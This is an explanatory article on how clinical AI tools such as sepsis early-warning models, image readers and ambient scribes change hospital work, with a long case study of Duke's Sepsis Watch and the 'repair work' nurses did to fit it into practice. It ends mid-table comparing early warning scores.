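# How AI tools change clinical work: repair, responsibility and evaluation in hospitals

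## Clinical AI tools and the idea of repair work

Clinical AI is software that uses patterns it finds in medical data to do part of the work of patient care, such as estimating who is about to get worse, marking a suspicious area on a scan or writing up a consultation. Medicine has used statistical risk scores for decades, and computerised records gave them a steady supply of data. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of US hospitals had a certified electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's software for patient data, orders and notes, in 2008, and 99% had one in 2024. Most clinical AI takes its inputs from the EHR, and staff often read the output there too.

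Nurses know which doctor to call and how to phrase a concern, and doctors know whose concerns to take seriously. New software that reports a patient's risk disrupts these settled ways of communicating, and someone has to restore them. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospital, called that effort repair work.

### The tools

Early warning models repeatedly score a patient's risk of events such as sudden deterioration or sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. When the score passes a set level, the software notifies someone, in many hospitals a member of the rapid response team (RRT). These critical-care staff, often nurses, go to or advise on patients who are getting worse outside intensive care. The US government's health-technology office, ONC, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their EHR in 2024, up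 from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients' conditions would develop. Among the largest hospitals, 96% used predictive AI, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100 beds. Use was also higher among hospitals that belonged to a larger system than among independent ones (86% against 37%).

AI image readers examine X-rays, CT scans, mammograms or photographs of the retina. Some mark findings for the radiologist, and others reorder the queue so that urgent scans come first. *AI Adoption in US Hospitals Statistics* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices, which isn't limited to image readers, had 1,615 entries in September 2026. The list records which devices may be sold, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use them.

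Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. They have spread quickly. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, studied the 2,784 US hospitals that use software from Epic, the country's largest EHR vendor, and classed 62.6% as adopters by June 2025. Message drafters similarly propose a reply to a patient's written question, which a nurse or doctor edits and sends. Nurses also use AI for patient education and paperwork. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses use AI every day.

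Tools that advise or prescribe take on more of what doctors regard as their own work than other tools do. Most recommend a treatment and leave the decision to a clinician. In ONC's survey, 45% of hospitals with predictive AI used it this way in 2024, barely more than the year before. The idea of letting tools prescribe without a clinician approving each case is much newer. *Clinical AI*, a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), uses autonomous prescribing for high blood pressure as an example and lists legal liability among the unresolved issues.

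### What a score can tell a hospital

An early warning model produces a score, and the hospital must choose an alert threshold, which is how high the score must be before staff are alerted. As an example, consider one model run at two thresholds on 1,000 hypothetical inpatients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 60 |
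| Flagged, and develop sepsis | 40 | 24 |
| Flagged, and do not | 160 | 36 |
| Develop sepsis without a flag | 10 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 = 80% | 24 of 50 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 200 = 20% | 24 of 60 = 40% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to have it. Raising the threshold in this example produces 140 fewer alerts but misses 16 more patients. There is no formula for deciding whether that is better overall. If a nurse needs ten minutes to look into each alert, the work takes about 33 hours at the lower threshold and ten at the higher one, so the choice depends on which staff are available and how much a delay would harm the patient. It also depends on staff patience, because people who receive many useless alerts tend to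 start dismissing all of them, a habit known as alert fatigue.

Developers often quote a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who will not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes the AUROC a fair way to compare two models on the same patients.

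The AUROC is a poor guide to what will happen on a ward, because it covers all possible thresholds at once and a hospital has to work with one. Both columns of the table describe the same model with the same AUROC. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the condition is, whereas PPV depends on it heavily. Suppose the hospital moves the model to a unit where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and the model separates sick from well exactly as before. At the lower threshold it now flags 8 of the 10, along with about 167 of the other 990. PPV drops from 20% to under 5%, while the AUROC stays the same. As developers usually calculate it, the AUROC also leaves out timing, so a high score can improve it even if the score appears after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

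### Installing a tool and integrating it

A hospital has installed a tool once the software runs, the data feed works and the output appears on a screen. Integrating the tool means fitting it into the roles, routines and systems of the workplace, so that someone has the job of looking at that screen, knows whom to tell and has the time to do it, and the person they tell takes the message seriously.

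Adoption surveys mostly measure installation, though their wording makes this easy to miss. ONC describes predictive AI as "integrated" with the EHR when the model is built into the record system or staff can launch it from there. Yang and Graetz counted a hospital as an adopter of ambient scribes if its parent health system had installed one or was still installing it. Their 62.6% adoption figure therefore includes hospitals where no doctor had yet used the software.

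The gap between adopting a tool and integrating it into clinical work can be large. Laurent cites a 2025 survey of 43 health systems in which all had at least begun piloting an ambient scribe, but only 14% had fully deployed one. He also cites work by the Peterson Health Technology Institute on hospitals that offered a scribe to all their clinicians, where regular use typically settled between 20% and 50%. Low use does not prove that integration failed, since some doctors may have tried the tool and sensibly gone back to typing. But if a hospital reports only its licences, it cannot tell whether doctors decided against the tool or never found a way to fit it into their work.

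### Where the idea of repair comes from

In the 1980s, the sociologist Anselm Strauss studied a kind of hospital labour that appears in few job descriptions. A patient's care consists of many separate tasks, and somebody has to coordinate them, for example by getting a scan done before the surgeon comes round or noticing that two specialists have given contradictory orders. Strauss called this articulation work, using "articulation" to mean joining parts together, as a joint connects two bones.

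Such work is easy to overlook. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Susan Leigh Star and Strauss (1999) argued that no work is visible or invisible by nature. People judge that work has happened from signs such as a finished object or visible strain, and which signs count depends on the setting. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation research, sorts their cases by whether the worker, the product or both go unseen. The worker goes unseen, for example, when a domestic cleaner's employer sees only the clean house. A nurse who spends ten minutes on the phone finding the right doctor is in plain view of the whole ward, yet the EHR may show only the order that the doctor eventually placed.

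Hospitals should not necessarily record everything. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Star and Strauss's paper appeared, warns that revealing work can have drawbacks, as concealing it can. For example, a manager could use a log meant to give nurses credit for their phone calls to ration those calls.

The word "repair" entered this discussion with Jackson (2014), in *Rethinking Repair*. Steven Jackson asks what the study of technology would look like if it began from breakdown and decay instead of invention. His opening example is the shipbreaking beaches of Bangladesh, where workers with blowtorches take apart ocean freighters in a matter of weeks. He notes that few histories of great ships cover this stage. Jackson treats repair as a form of articulation work and argues that an invention has limited effect in the world until it is "extended, sustained, and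 completed in repair". He also asks whether people who fix things know something about a technology that its designers and users do not. He means repair to cover social arrangements as well as machines, though much of his material is about ships and phones.

Elish and Watkins applied the social side of repair to AI. In their report for the research institute Data & Society, they argue that putting an AI system into a hospital breaks social structures, which people must then mend before the technology can work as intended. At Duke, most of that work fell to rapid response nurses, who had to find ways to tell doctors, who ranked above them, about risk scores. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with two of the staff involved, describes what broke as norms, expectations and context.

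Repair work is what staff do to restore the working relations, routines and information flows that a new tool has disrupted. Elish and Watkins also hold that people who praise only the building of AI undervalue the workers, often women, who make it function day to day. The accuracy of their description does not depend on this value judgement.

### The same work without AI

Researchers have applied the concept to software without AI. In 2025, the study *Repair Work in Electronic Medication Management* appeared in *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, the journal that had published Star and Strauss's paper. Two Norwegian interview studies describe such work in detail.

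For *Medication Reconciliation as Repair Work*, Ellingsen, Hertzum and colleagues (2024) asked staff at Narvik Hospital how they establish what a newly admitted patient is taking. The physician starts with the hospital's own record, adds new items from a national prescription database, checks a separate summary record for anything the patient has collected from a pharmacy, and may ask the home care service for its list. Then she asks the patient, who may say that he was given a drug but never took it. The pharmacist who goes over the list afterwards almost always finds something wrong. Norway is building a single shared medication list, but Ellingsen and colleagues expect the checking to continue because no database records what people actually take at home.

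The gaps are wider outside hospitals. *The Everyday Hassles of Managing Medication Changes in Long-Term Care* (Hertzum, Ellingsen and Malm-Nicolaisen, 2025) draws on interviews with six nurses in nursing homes and home care. When an on-call doctor changes a prescription by phone at night, the nurse has to enter the change again because the doctor's system isn't connected to the nursing home's. When a hospital discharges a patient, the nurses work from a provisional paper list and compare it with the final one a couple of days later. One nurse said that patients got a new medicine a day or two late several times a month. The nurses found the copying tiresome and wanted to stop doing it. But Hertzum and colleagues noticed that each act of copying was also a chance to catch a mistake, so software that does away with the copying can also remove a safety check.

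These studies are small, and they stretch the concept of repair. The Norwegian nurses were making up for records that had never fitted together, but the nurses at Duke were dealing with something new. If all coordination counts as repair, we learn little from being told that AI tools create repair work.

### A passing cost or a lasting one

A simpler explanation is that "repair work" is an inflated term for the early problems that come with any new system. People learn the system, the project team fixes the worst faults, and the extra effort fades after some months. On this view, a hospital should budget for repair work once, as it does for training.

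*The organization is a repair shop* describes how a metal can manufacturer in southern Germany, with about 115 employees, replaced the software that ran its orders and stock. On the day of the switch, the shipping department did not know which labels to use and finished goods piled up, but staff solved the problem by the next day. The new system also required shift supervisors to register finished goods on a computer before they could be shipped, but the supervisors were busy restarting machines. The firm gave the task back to the planning department, whose staff now carried slips of paper from the factory office and typed in their contents. Two years later, people were still patching the system. They had also been patching things before it arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the work the software had caused.

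*Tinkering Around Healthcare Infrastructures* (Piras and Zanutto, 2016) examined a hospital information system long after its launch to find out whether workarounds are by-products of such systems or an intrinsic part of them. It concluded that the system owed much of its effectiveness to nurses who kept data moving between programs. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that repair work is a cost that fades over time. The people who do the work may not see it as a cost, either. Aarhus University's *Repair as empowerment* describes research by Claus Bossen and Naja Holten Møller on medical secretaries at a Danish hospital, where a new EHR had threatened to take away much of the secretaries' work. They found that the secretaries turned the system's problems to their own advantage.

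These cases suggest what to look for with a sepsis alert or an ambient scribe, though none of them involves AI and they do not settle what will happen. If the effort is temporary, the hours staff spend on it should fall over the first year or two and stay low after the people who managed the launch move on. If it is lasting, the hours should level off well above zero, or reappear in somebody else's job, as they did at the can factory. Researchers need a count of hours from before the tool arrived, because hospital staff were already doing a great deal of articulation work. Interviews from the launch months cannot show whether the effort is temporary or lasting, because everyone would be busy then in either case.

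## Sepsis Watch at Duke: what the tool disrupted and how nurses repaired it

Sepsis Watch is software that identifies emergency patients who have sepsis or may soon develop it, and helps staff track their treatment. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed it in-house and began using it on 5 November 2018. Elish and Watkins based their account of repair work on this launch. The people who built the tool have also written about it at length and are fairly open about what went wrong.

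### Why a nurse makes a phone call

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs within hours. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, the Duke team's own case study, estimate that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital develops sepsis and that about one in ten of those dies there. There is no single test for it. Doctors can test blood for the underlying infection, but the laboratory updates the results only at 24 and 48 hours. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, quotes an emergency doctor who contrasted sepsis with a broken bone, which a doctor can see on an X-ray.

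Specialists don't agree on what sepsis is, either. Different definitions identify different patients, and when experts from across the US reviewed the same cases, they often disagreed about who had it. According to *How Novant cut sepsis mortality in half* in Becker's Hospital Review, insurers increasingly favour a 2016 definition that requires life-threatening organ dysfunction. The hospital group Novant Health still uses an older one that relies on early symptoms, and largely credits that choice for cutting its sepsis mortality by more than half since 2021. Anyone who builds a sepsis model has to choose a definition first, because it determines which predictions count as correct.

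Duke's clinicians chose criteria in line with the sepsis bundle (SEP-1), the set of timed tests and treatments on which US hospitals have had to report to the government since 2015. Complying requires dozens of steps within six hours. The clinicians believed that most failures happened during these steps, after somebody had already recognised the sepsis. The hospital's figures fit that view. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports on 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the emergency department in the six months to August 2018. Within three hours, 90% of them had blood cultures taken, 77% had a test for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and 62% received antibiotics. Only 51% had all three. Doctors rarely order blood cultures unless they suspect an infection, so somebody had probably suspected one in most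 of these patients.

Duke had already tried a conventional alert based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up how far a few measurements deviate from their normal ranges. For some high-risk patients, the alert fired more than 100 times a day. Staff cancelled 86% of the alerts, and patients did no better. Elish reports that nurses dismissed 63.4%. The two figures may count different things, but both show that staff dismissed most alerts. The Sepsis Watch team therefore decided to have a nurse elsewhere in the hospital screen alerts and then phone a doctor, instead of sending them straight to the people treating the patients.

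### From the score to the treatment

The software copies each emergency patient's data from the EHR every five minutes and applies fixed rules to check whether the patient already meets Duke's criteria for sepsis. Once an hour, a machine learning model also estimates the risk that the patient will meet them within the next four hours. According to Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*, the model uses 86 variables, including past illnesses, vital signs and test results.

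Hospital data are patchy because staff may check one patient every few minutes and another every few hours. The original model worked in two steps. First, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a range of plausible curves through scattered measurements, estimated each reading for every hour. A recurrent neural network, which works through a series in order and keeps a running summary of earlier values, then turned these estimates into a risk between 0 and 1. For the launch, the team left out the Gaussian process because without it the network did nearly as well and the software was simpler to build.

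The model also uses clinicians' actions as inputs, such as measuring a patient's lactate or giving antibiotics. Including these actions made it more accurate. But a doctor who takes them often already suspects an infection, which later led to complaints.

Each patient appears on a tablet as a coloured card. Black means that the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, red means high risk, orange medium and yellow low. A nurse from the rapid response team (RRT) carries the tablet for a 12-hour shift and fits the work around other duties. These nurses came from the cardiac intensive care unit, according to *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the in-house group that built the tool.

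For every black or red card, the nurse was to phone the attending physician, the senior emergency doctor responsible for the patient. The physician decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat, and was to move the card only after the two had spoken. The card then went to "Screened" if the physician ruled out sepsis, "Monitoring" if the patient needed a further look, or "Treatment" if sepsis was confirmed.

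The treatment list has timers for the parts of the bundle due within three and six hours. The nurse watches for missed steps, such as antibiotics that a doctor has ordered but nobody has given, and rings the emergency department to get them done. The nurse also leaves a standard note in the EHR so that the ward doctors who take over the patient's care can complete the remaining steps.

A card turns red when the risk score passes 60%. At that threshold the model's positive predictive value (PPV) was 20%, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with red cards went on to develop sepsis. The score is easy to misread as a true probability, which would require at least 60 of those 100 to develop it. The designers replaced the number with colours to make the display quicker to read, which also makes this mistake less likely.

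The team set the alert threshold with one nurse's workload in mind, allowing at most four red alerts an hour. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check that the threshold was sensible. Before launch, the team ran the model silently for three months, scoring live patients without alerting the staff treating them. The model flagged about seven patients a day as red. At a positive predictive value of 20%, only one or two of those are real cases, so a nurse who calls a busy doctor about a red alert is usually raising a false alarm.

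The tool marked another 14 patients a day as black. The fixed rules therefore produced about two-thirds of the cards that required a phone call, and the neural network produced only a third.

### Ringing a doctor who outranks you

Most of the evidence about these calls comes from two sets of interviews. For the case study by Sendak and colleagues, an independently funded anthropologist conducted 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and observed clinical work for more than thirty hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight RRT nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. People who had built the tool co-wrote both papers. Several of them are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company, though they hold no shares in the company. Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped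 to design Sepsis Watch, and all 15 were invited to take part by their department leaders. These ties would tend to make the accounts more favorable, so the complaints deserve more weight than the praise.

The RRT nurses had barely dealt with the emergency physicians before Sepsis Watch. Now they had to phone them, unasked, about the physicians' own patients, rather than raise a concern in passing as a nurse who works beside a doctor can. One nurse said of the physicians to Sandhu, "They don't know who we are, they don't really know what we do."

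The nurses worked out how to start these conversations with doctors. One said she usually gives her name, says she is calling from Sepsis Watch and asks how the doctor is. She then names the patient and the bed, mentions the cough that brought him in and the tests and antibiotics already under way, and asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details show that she has read the chart, and the question leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Other nurses stressed being brief, direct and polite. Data & Society describes this tact as emotional labour.

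Deference carries a risk, however. One nurse said of physicians who were not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them", because they could see the patient and she could not. That is reasonable when four red cards in five are false alarms, but it means the nurse may not object when a physician wrongly dismisses a real case, which is when a warning matters most. Another nurse thought that telling a physician to start antibiotics would be received badly from a distance and might work better if she were in the emergency department.

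Duke's registered plan for studying the tool included a second phase in which the RRT could order treatment itself under an agreed protocol. This would have changed the balance of authority far more than the phone calls did.

### Judging patients from a screen

RRT nurses normally assess patients at the bedside. For Sepsis Watch, they had to assess patients from another part of the hospital and would probably never meet them. The designers had expected a nurse to see the card and make the call, but the nurses first opened the patient's full chart to read the history, test results and, above all, emergency staff's notes. One interviewee called this "due diligence". Sandhu's description of the procedure includes the chart review as a standard step, so this improvised step seems to have become part of the official method.

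Nurses also kept a standard paper form alongside the tablet. The team didn't try to get rid of the form when it released a new version of the software in January 2019. The new version allowed longer comments (200 characters instead of 80) and marked doctors' orders for tests and drugs that staff had not yet carried out.

Reading the chart works less well early in a visit, when there is little in it. Nurses told Sandhu they felt uncomfortable assessing a high-risk patient on so little information, and they often waited for more before calling the physician. This uses up some of the time the model is meant to save. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the model could predict sepsis a median of five hours before it showed clinically. By the time the chart supports the score, the physician may have noticed the problem too, but a nurse who calls at once has only the tool's colour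 rating to report. Sandhu treats the waiting as a safety problem to solve through training or a different workflow, but training would not add information to the chart.

### Answering for a score without reasons

Sepsis Watch gives no reasons for its scores. The team accepted this from the start because clinical leaders cared more about positive predictive value than about interpreting the model, and because hospitals treat sepsis in much the same way whatever caused it. Sendak and colleagues argued more generally that doctors can trust AI without an explanation of its output. Doctors already act on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work. Sepsis is also poorly understood, so it is unclear what would count as a correct explanation of a score. The case study takes its title from a team member's remark that the body is a black box.

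The team tried to earn trust in other ways, by training the model on Duke's own patients, involving clinicians in choosing the data and presenting both successes and failures at staff meetings. Elish found that statistics persuaded managers and individual cases persuaded frontline staff. The team also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label. The sheet reports an AUROC of 0.882 on patients from 2014 and 2015 and 0.943 on emergency visits in 2018. It warns that the developers had not tested the model in intensive care and that the model provides no rationale for its scores. It also tells hospitals to stop using the model if its performance gets worse or clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it.

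The comparison with laboratory tests is weaker than it looks. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors can trust a test they don't understand because regulators make sure it is reliable. Duke worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, which exempted it from the rules for diagnostic devices. Its doctors therefore had to rely on the hospital's own assurance that the tool was reliable. The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all its communications and presentations, so doctors weren't told everything about the tool.

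The interviews also show that physicians did want reasons. They asked the nurses why a patient who didn't look septic had come up as high risk. The nurses could not say, but they could point to something in the chart that made the concern plausible. Sendak and colleagues concede that doctors have to justify a clinical decision even when nobody can explain the model's output, and that connecting the two takes "significant labor". Nurses did much of that work at Duke.

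The launch shows that a hospital can put an unexplained model into daily use, but it did not include a comparison with a version that gave reasons, which might have saved the nurses some work or won over more physicians. The best support for the team's position is the difference between nurses and physicians. Nurses came to trust the model as they saw it flag patients who later arrived in their own unit with sepsis. Physicians, who never saw the screen, trusted it less, and several asked to hear about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. Finding out whether the tool had been right seems to have mattered a good deal to both groups.

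### Interruptions and fear of lawsuits

An emergency physician might be resuscitating a patient when a nurse calls. One nurse said it could then take an hour or two to reach the doctor. To make the calls less disruptive, nurses grouped cases from the same part of the department into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. According to Data & Society's talk with Duke staff, the nurses also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

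Physicians said they were less likely to ignore a person than a pop-up, but they still resented the calls. "Every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow," one told Sandhu. The calls also went only to the attending physician, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse and pass on the message. Calls about late treatments went through an intermediary too at first. The RRT nurse called the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team changed this early on so that the RRT nurse called the bedside nurse directly.

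Some physicians hadn't heard of Sepsis Watch when the first calls came, despite emails and presentations at faculty meetings. A nurse recalled that they asked who she was and whether the call had something to do with a lawsuit. They feared being sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. A phone warning can be used to show that a doctor knew of the risk, however a court would judge that evidence.

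The emergency department's medical and nursing directors sent further messages to explain the tool. The nurses also did much of the explaining, in individual calls. One physician told Sandhu that he had at first been unsure what it meant to start the bundle or keep watching a patient, and that the nurses had since become better at guiding doctors to an answer.

### What managers supplied

Nurses could change how they made a call, but they needed managers to change the procedure. Duke set up a governance committee with leaders from emergency medicine, nursing, hospital medicine, IT and the innovation group. It met monthly, approved changes to the software and the workflow, and reviewed individual cases in which treatment had failed. It also received weekly figures on how many patients the tool had flagged, how long they stayed on the first list and how often staff completed the bundle on time.

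Training took place in person, on a copy of the software filled with invented patients, and staff from the innovation group then joined nurses on their shifts for the first two weeks. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the groups that would have to talk to each other. The hospital also created a full-time post to support the nurses and deal with all the departments that the new workflow affected.

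Building and launching Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, according to Sendak's implementation paper, or roughly four people working full-time for a year. That excludes the time of the students and trainees who helped, as well as the nurses' continuing work after launch. If reading a chart and making a call takes ten minutes per card, nurses spend three and a half hours on the 21 black and red cards that appear on an average day.

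Some of the repair work at Duke was temporary, because the confusion over who was calling and the worry about lawsuits eased within months. But nurses have to read a chart and approach a doctor for each new card, and this work will continue as long as the workflow does. A hospital that budgets only for the launch would leave it out.

The nurses Sandhu interviewed took pride in the Sepsis Watch role and enjoyed the detective work, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit. Three of the eight had helped design the tool, so they may not be typical. One nurse recommended recruiting volunteers rather than forcing the job on people who didn't want it, which suggests that some colleagues were less keen. Hospitals may still undervalue this work, as Elish and Watkins claim, even if nurses like it. Duke did pay for a new support post, but the RRT nurses made their calls on top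 of their other clinical duties.

### Calls that told doctors nothing new

Physicians mainly objected that they already knew the patient might have sepsis. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. He thought the order showed that he had already considered infection and wasn't worried enough to start the full sepsis bundle. He seemed to suspect that the order itself had prompted the call, which is plausible because the model updates its score every hour and its inputs include clinicians' actions. For patients like his, the call would then be based on the doctor's own concern from an hour earlier.

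Physicians also reported missed cases and false alarms. One said that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without the physician getting a call about them, while many of the false alarms concerned people with chronic lung disease. Several thought the hospital had chosen the wrong place for the tool. They argued that emergency doctors at a large teaching hospital think about sepsis all the time, and that the tool would be more useful to trainees, smaller hospitals or departments where sepsis is rarer.

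These complaints concern whether the call tells doctors anything new about a diagnosis, but the team had built most of the software to make sure that treatment was completed. Before the launch, about half of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis did not get all three basic treatment steps in time. A call that tells a doctor nothing new can still start the timers and make a nurse responsible for following up on missing antibiotics. The hospital seems to have accepted both the complaints and this reason for calling. After the interviews, it stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already begun treatment.

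Some physicians changed their behaviour without waiting for a call. One said she pictured the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs "looking down on me" and had become much more alert to sepsis as a result, which she thought was partly a good thing. This feeling of being watched makes the tool harder to evaluate, because it may lead doctors to treat sepsis faster even if the predictions are worthless.

### Whether patients did better

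Duke registered a study of the launch in advance. The main outcome was completion of the bundle, and secondary outcomes included deaths and time in hospital. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with no one assigned to ordinary care. The team planned to compare them with patients treated before the launch. It had considered randomising, but the small group of trained nurses would probably have used their new habits with the comparison patients too.

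The registry entry lists the study as completed but includes no results. Sendak's implementation paper, published a year after the pilot ended, leaves the effects on patients to future work. This gap is awkward because the team had set targets and openly discussed switching the tool off if it missed them. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in June 2019, as the pilot was finishing.

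The Duke Institute for Health Innovation states that, going by the hospital's quarterly reports to the government, compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1, the main outcome, has doubled since the launch, but it doesn't give the figures. The starting figure can't be the 51% in Sendak's paper, since twice that is more than 100%. It may well have been much lower, because the official reports use a random sample of charts, which staff check by hand against the full requirements. Even if compliance did double, the hospital had introduced training, weekly reports and close attention from senior managers along with the software, and any of these could have contributed.

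A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites rates from before the launch of Sepsis Watch, 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures, as evidence that the tool improved bundle compliance.

The health IT association HIMSS credits the Sepsis Watch programme with a 31% fall in Duke's sepsis mortality rate, in an article that also promotes its own scheme for grading hospitals' use of electronic records. The rate can fall without any lives being saved, because a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases, and including these patients lowers the death rate. The Duke study was due to collect monthly counts of sepsis diagnosis codes, according to trials.co's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* (2018), so the hospital should be able to check whether diagnoses rose as the death rate fell.

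How much completing the bundle helps patients is also uncertain. Sandhu describes a consensus that sepsis bundles improve outcomes, and several of the studies behind it found lower mortality where hospitals followed them. But patients who get the full bundle on time may differ from those who don't. Someone with a high fever and an obvious infection is easier to treat quickly than someone with vague symptoms, and may have been more likely to survive anyway. Sendak's paper cites evidence that giving antibiotics very early may not improve outcomes, and the study plan included checks for overtreatment. Four in five red cards were false alarms, so a hospital could raise its compliance score partly by giving antibiotics to people who didn't need them.

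Other hospitals have published more encouraging results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared patients before and after two emergency departments introduced a different model. Bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor about the concern in roughly 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that telling a doctor matters as well as the score, although nurses may have spoken up mainly about the patients who looked most ill.

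The model can also be simple. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a 255-bed community hospital that screened all its inpatients with a six-variable formula, and credits the screening with helping to lower sepsis mortality. Duke's physicians thought such a tool would be most useful in a hospital like this one.

Researchers have since tested the Sepsis Watch model outside Duke, on 205,005 patient visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Such a test can measure how well the scores identify sepsis in a different group of patients. To use the model, Summa would still have to decide who should call its emergency physicians and give them time to read the charts first.

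## Who receives an alert and what they can do about it

At Duke, a nurse elsewhere in the hospital phoned the doctor about Sepsis Watch's alerts. Other hospitals page the rapid response team (RRT), interrupt the doctor with a pop-up or show a coloured icon to everyone who looks after the patient. Several hospitals have measured patient outcomes under these arrangements, and those with the best outcomes did not always have the best models.

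### From a score to an action

When a score passes the alert threshold, the software notifies someone, who has to spot the message among many others. That person reads the chart or goes to the bedside to check whether the patient is getting worse. Then someone with the authority orders a test, a drug or a transfer, and someone else carries out the order.

An alert can fail at any of these steps. In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, the model raised an alert in 2,906 hospital stays, and clinicians reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of them. Some of the other alerts were probably false alarms that staff were right to dismiss.

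Which steps are easy depends on who receives the alert. A bedside nurse can repeat a blood pressure reading within minutes and knows how the patient looked an hour ago, but usually has to persuade a doctor to order treatment. A doctor can order treatment at once but is often elsewhere. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a study protocol from a 605-bed US hospital, describes physician teams with 12 patients on average and up to 20. The physicians walk between units and read records on mobile devices, while the nurses mostly stay in one unit with a computer, so a warning that appears only on the computer will reach the nurse first.

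RRT members have critical-care skills, but they don't know the patient and have to come from another part of the hospital. A nurse who works remotely can read charts without interruption but needs someone else to examine the patient.

A hospital can also alert the person who controls a single step in treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised project with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. For about half of them, the software showed a warning flag in the EHR and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group and 3.0 hours in the other. Pharmacists don't diagnose sepsis, but they are well placed to follow up when an antibiotic is late. The project tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

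### How many alerts to expect

A hospital can estimate the workload before it chooses a recipient:

alerts per day = patients × prevalence × sensitivity ÷ PPV

Multiplying the number of patients by the prevalence gives the number who have the condition. Multiplying that by the sensitivity gives the number of correct alerts, and dividing the number of correct alerts by the positive predictive value (PPV) gives the total number of alerts.

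Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients a day, of whom 13 (6.5%) have sepsis. A tool with 70% sensitivity flags about nine of them. If its PPV is 20%, those nine are a fifth of all alerts, so the hospital gets about 45 alerts a day. If each alert takes six minutes, staff spend about 4.5 hours a day on them. Doubling the PPV to 40% at the same sensitivity would halve that time. The formula counts one alert per patient, so software that repeats its warnings will produce more.

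The load on each nurse depends heavily on who does those 4.5 hours of work. Suppose each bedside nurse has five patients and works a 12-hour shift, which makes 80 nursing shifts a day. If the alerts go to bedside nurses, each nurse gets one about every two shifts and a correct one about every nine shifts. If they all go to a single RRT nurse, that nurse gets 22 or 23 per shift, of which four or five are correct.

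Spreading alerts across many people keeps the burden on each person small, but few of them see the tool make a correct prediction. The nurses at Duke came to trust Sepsis Watch because they repeatedly saw it make correct predictions. A bedside nurse who gets one correct alert in nine shifts has much less reason to take the next one seriously.

### How the Epic Deterioration Index ranks

The Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's record software, is a score from 0 to 100 that estimates a patient's risk of getting seriously worse. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared it with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. They counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care within 24 hours of the score.

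The best score, a machine learning model called eCART, had an AUROC of 0.895. Epic's index had 0.808, and only one score did worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up by hand, had 0.829. Edelson and colleagues also set a high-risk threshold for each score so that all of them gave false alarms on about the same share of readings from patients who did not deteriorate.

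| At the high-risk threshold | eCART | NEWS | Epic index |
|---|---|---|---|
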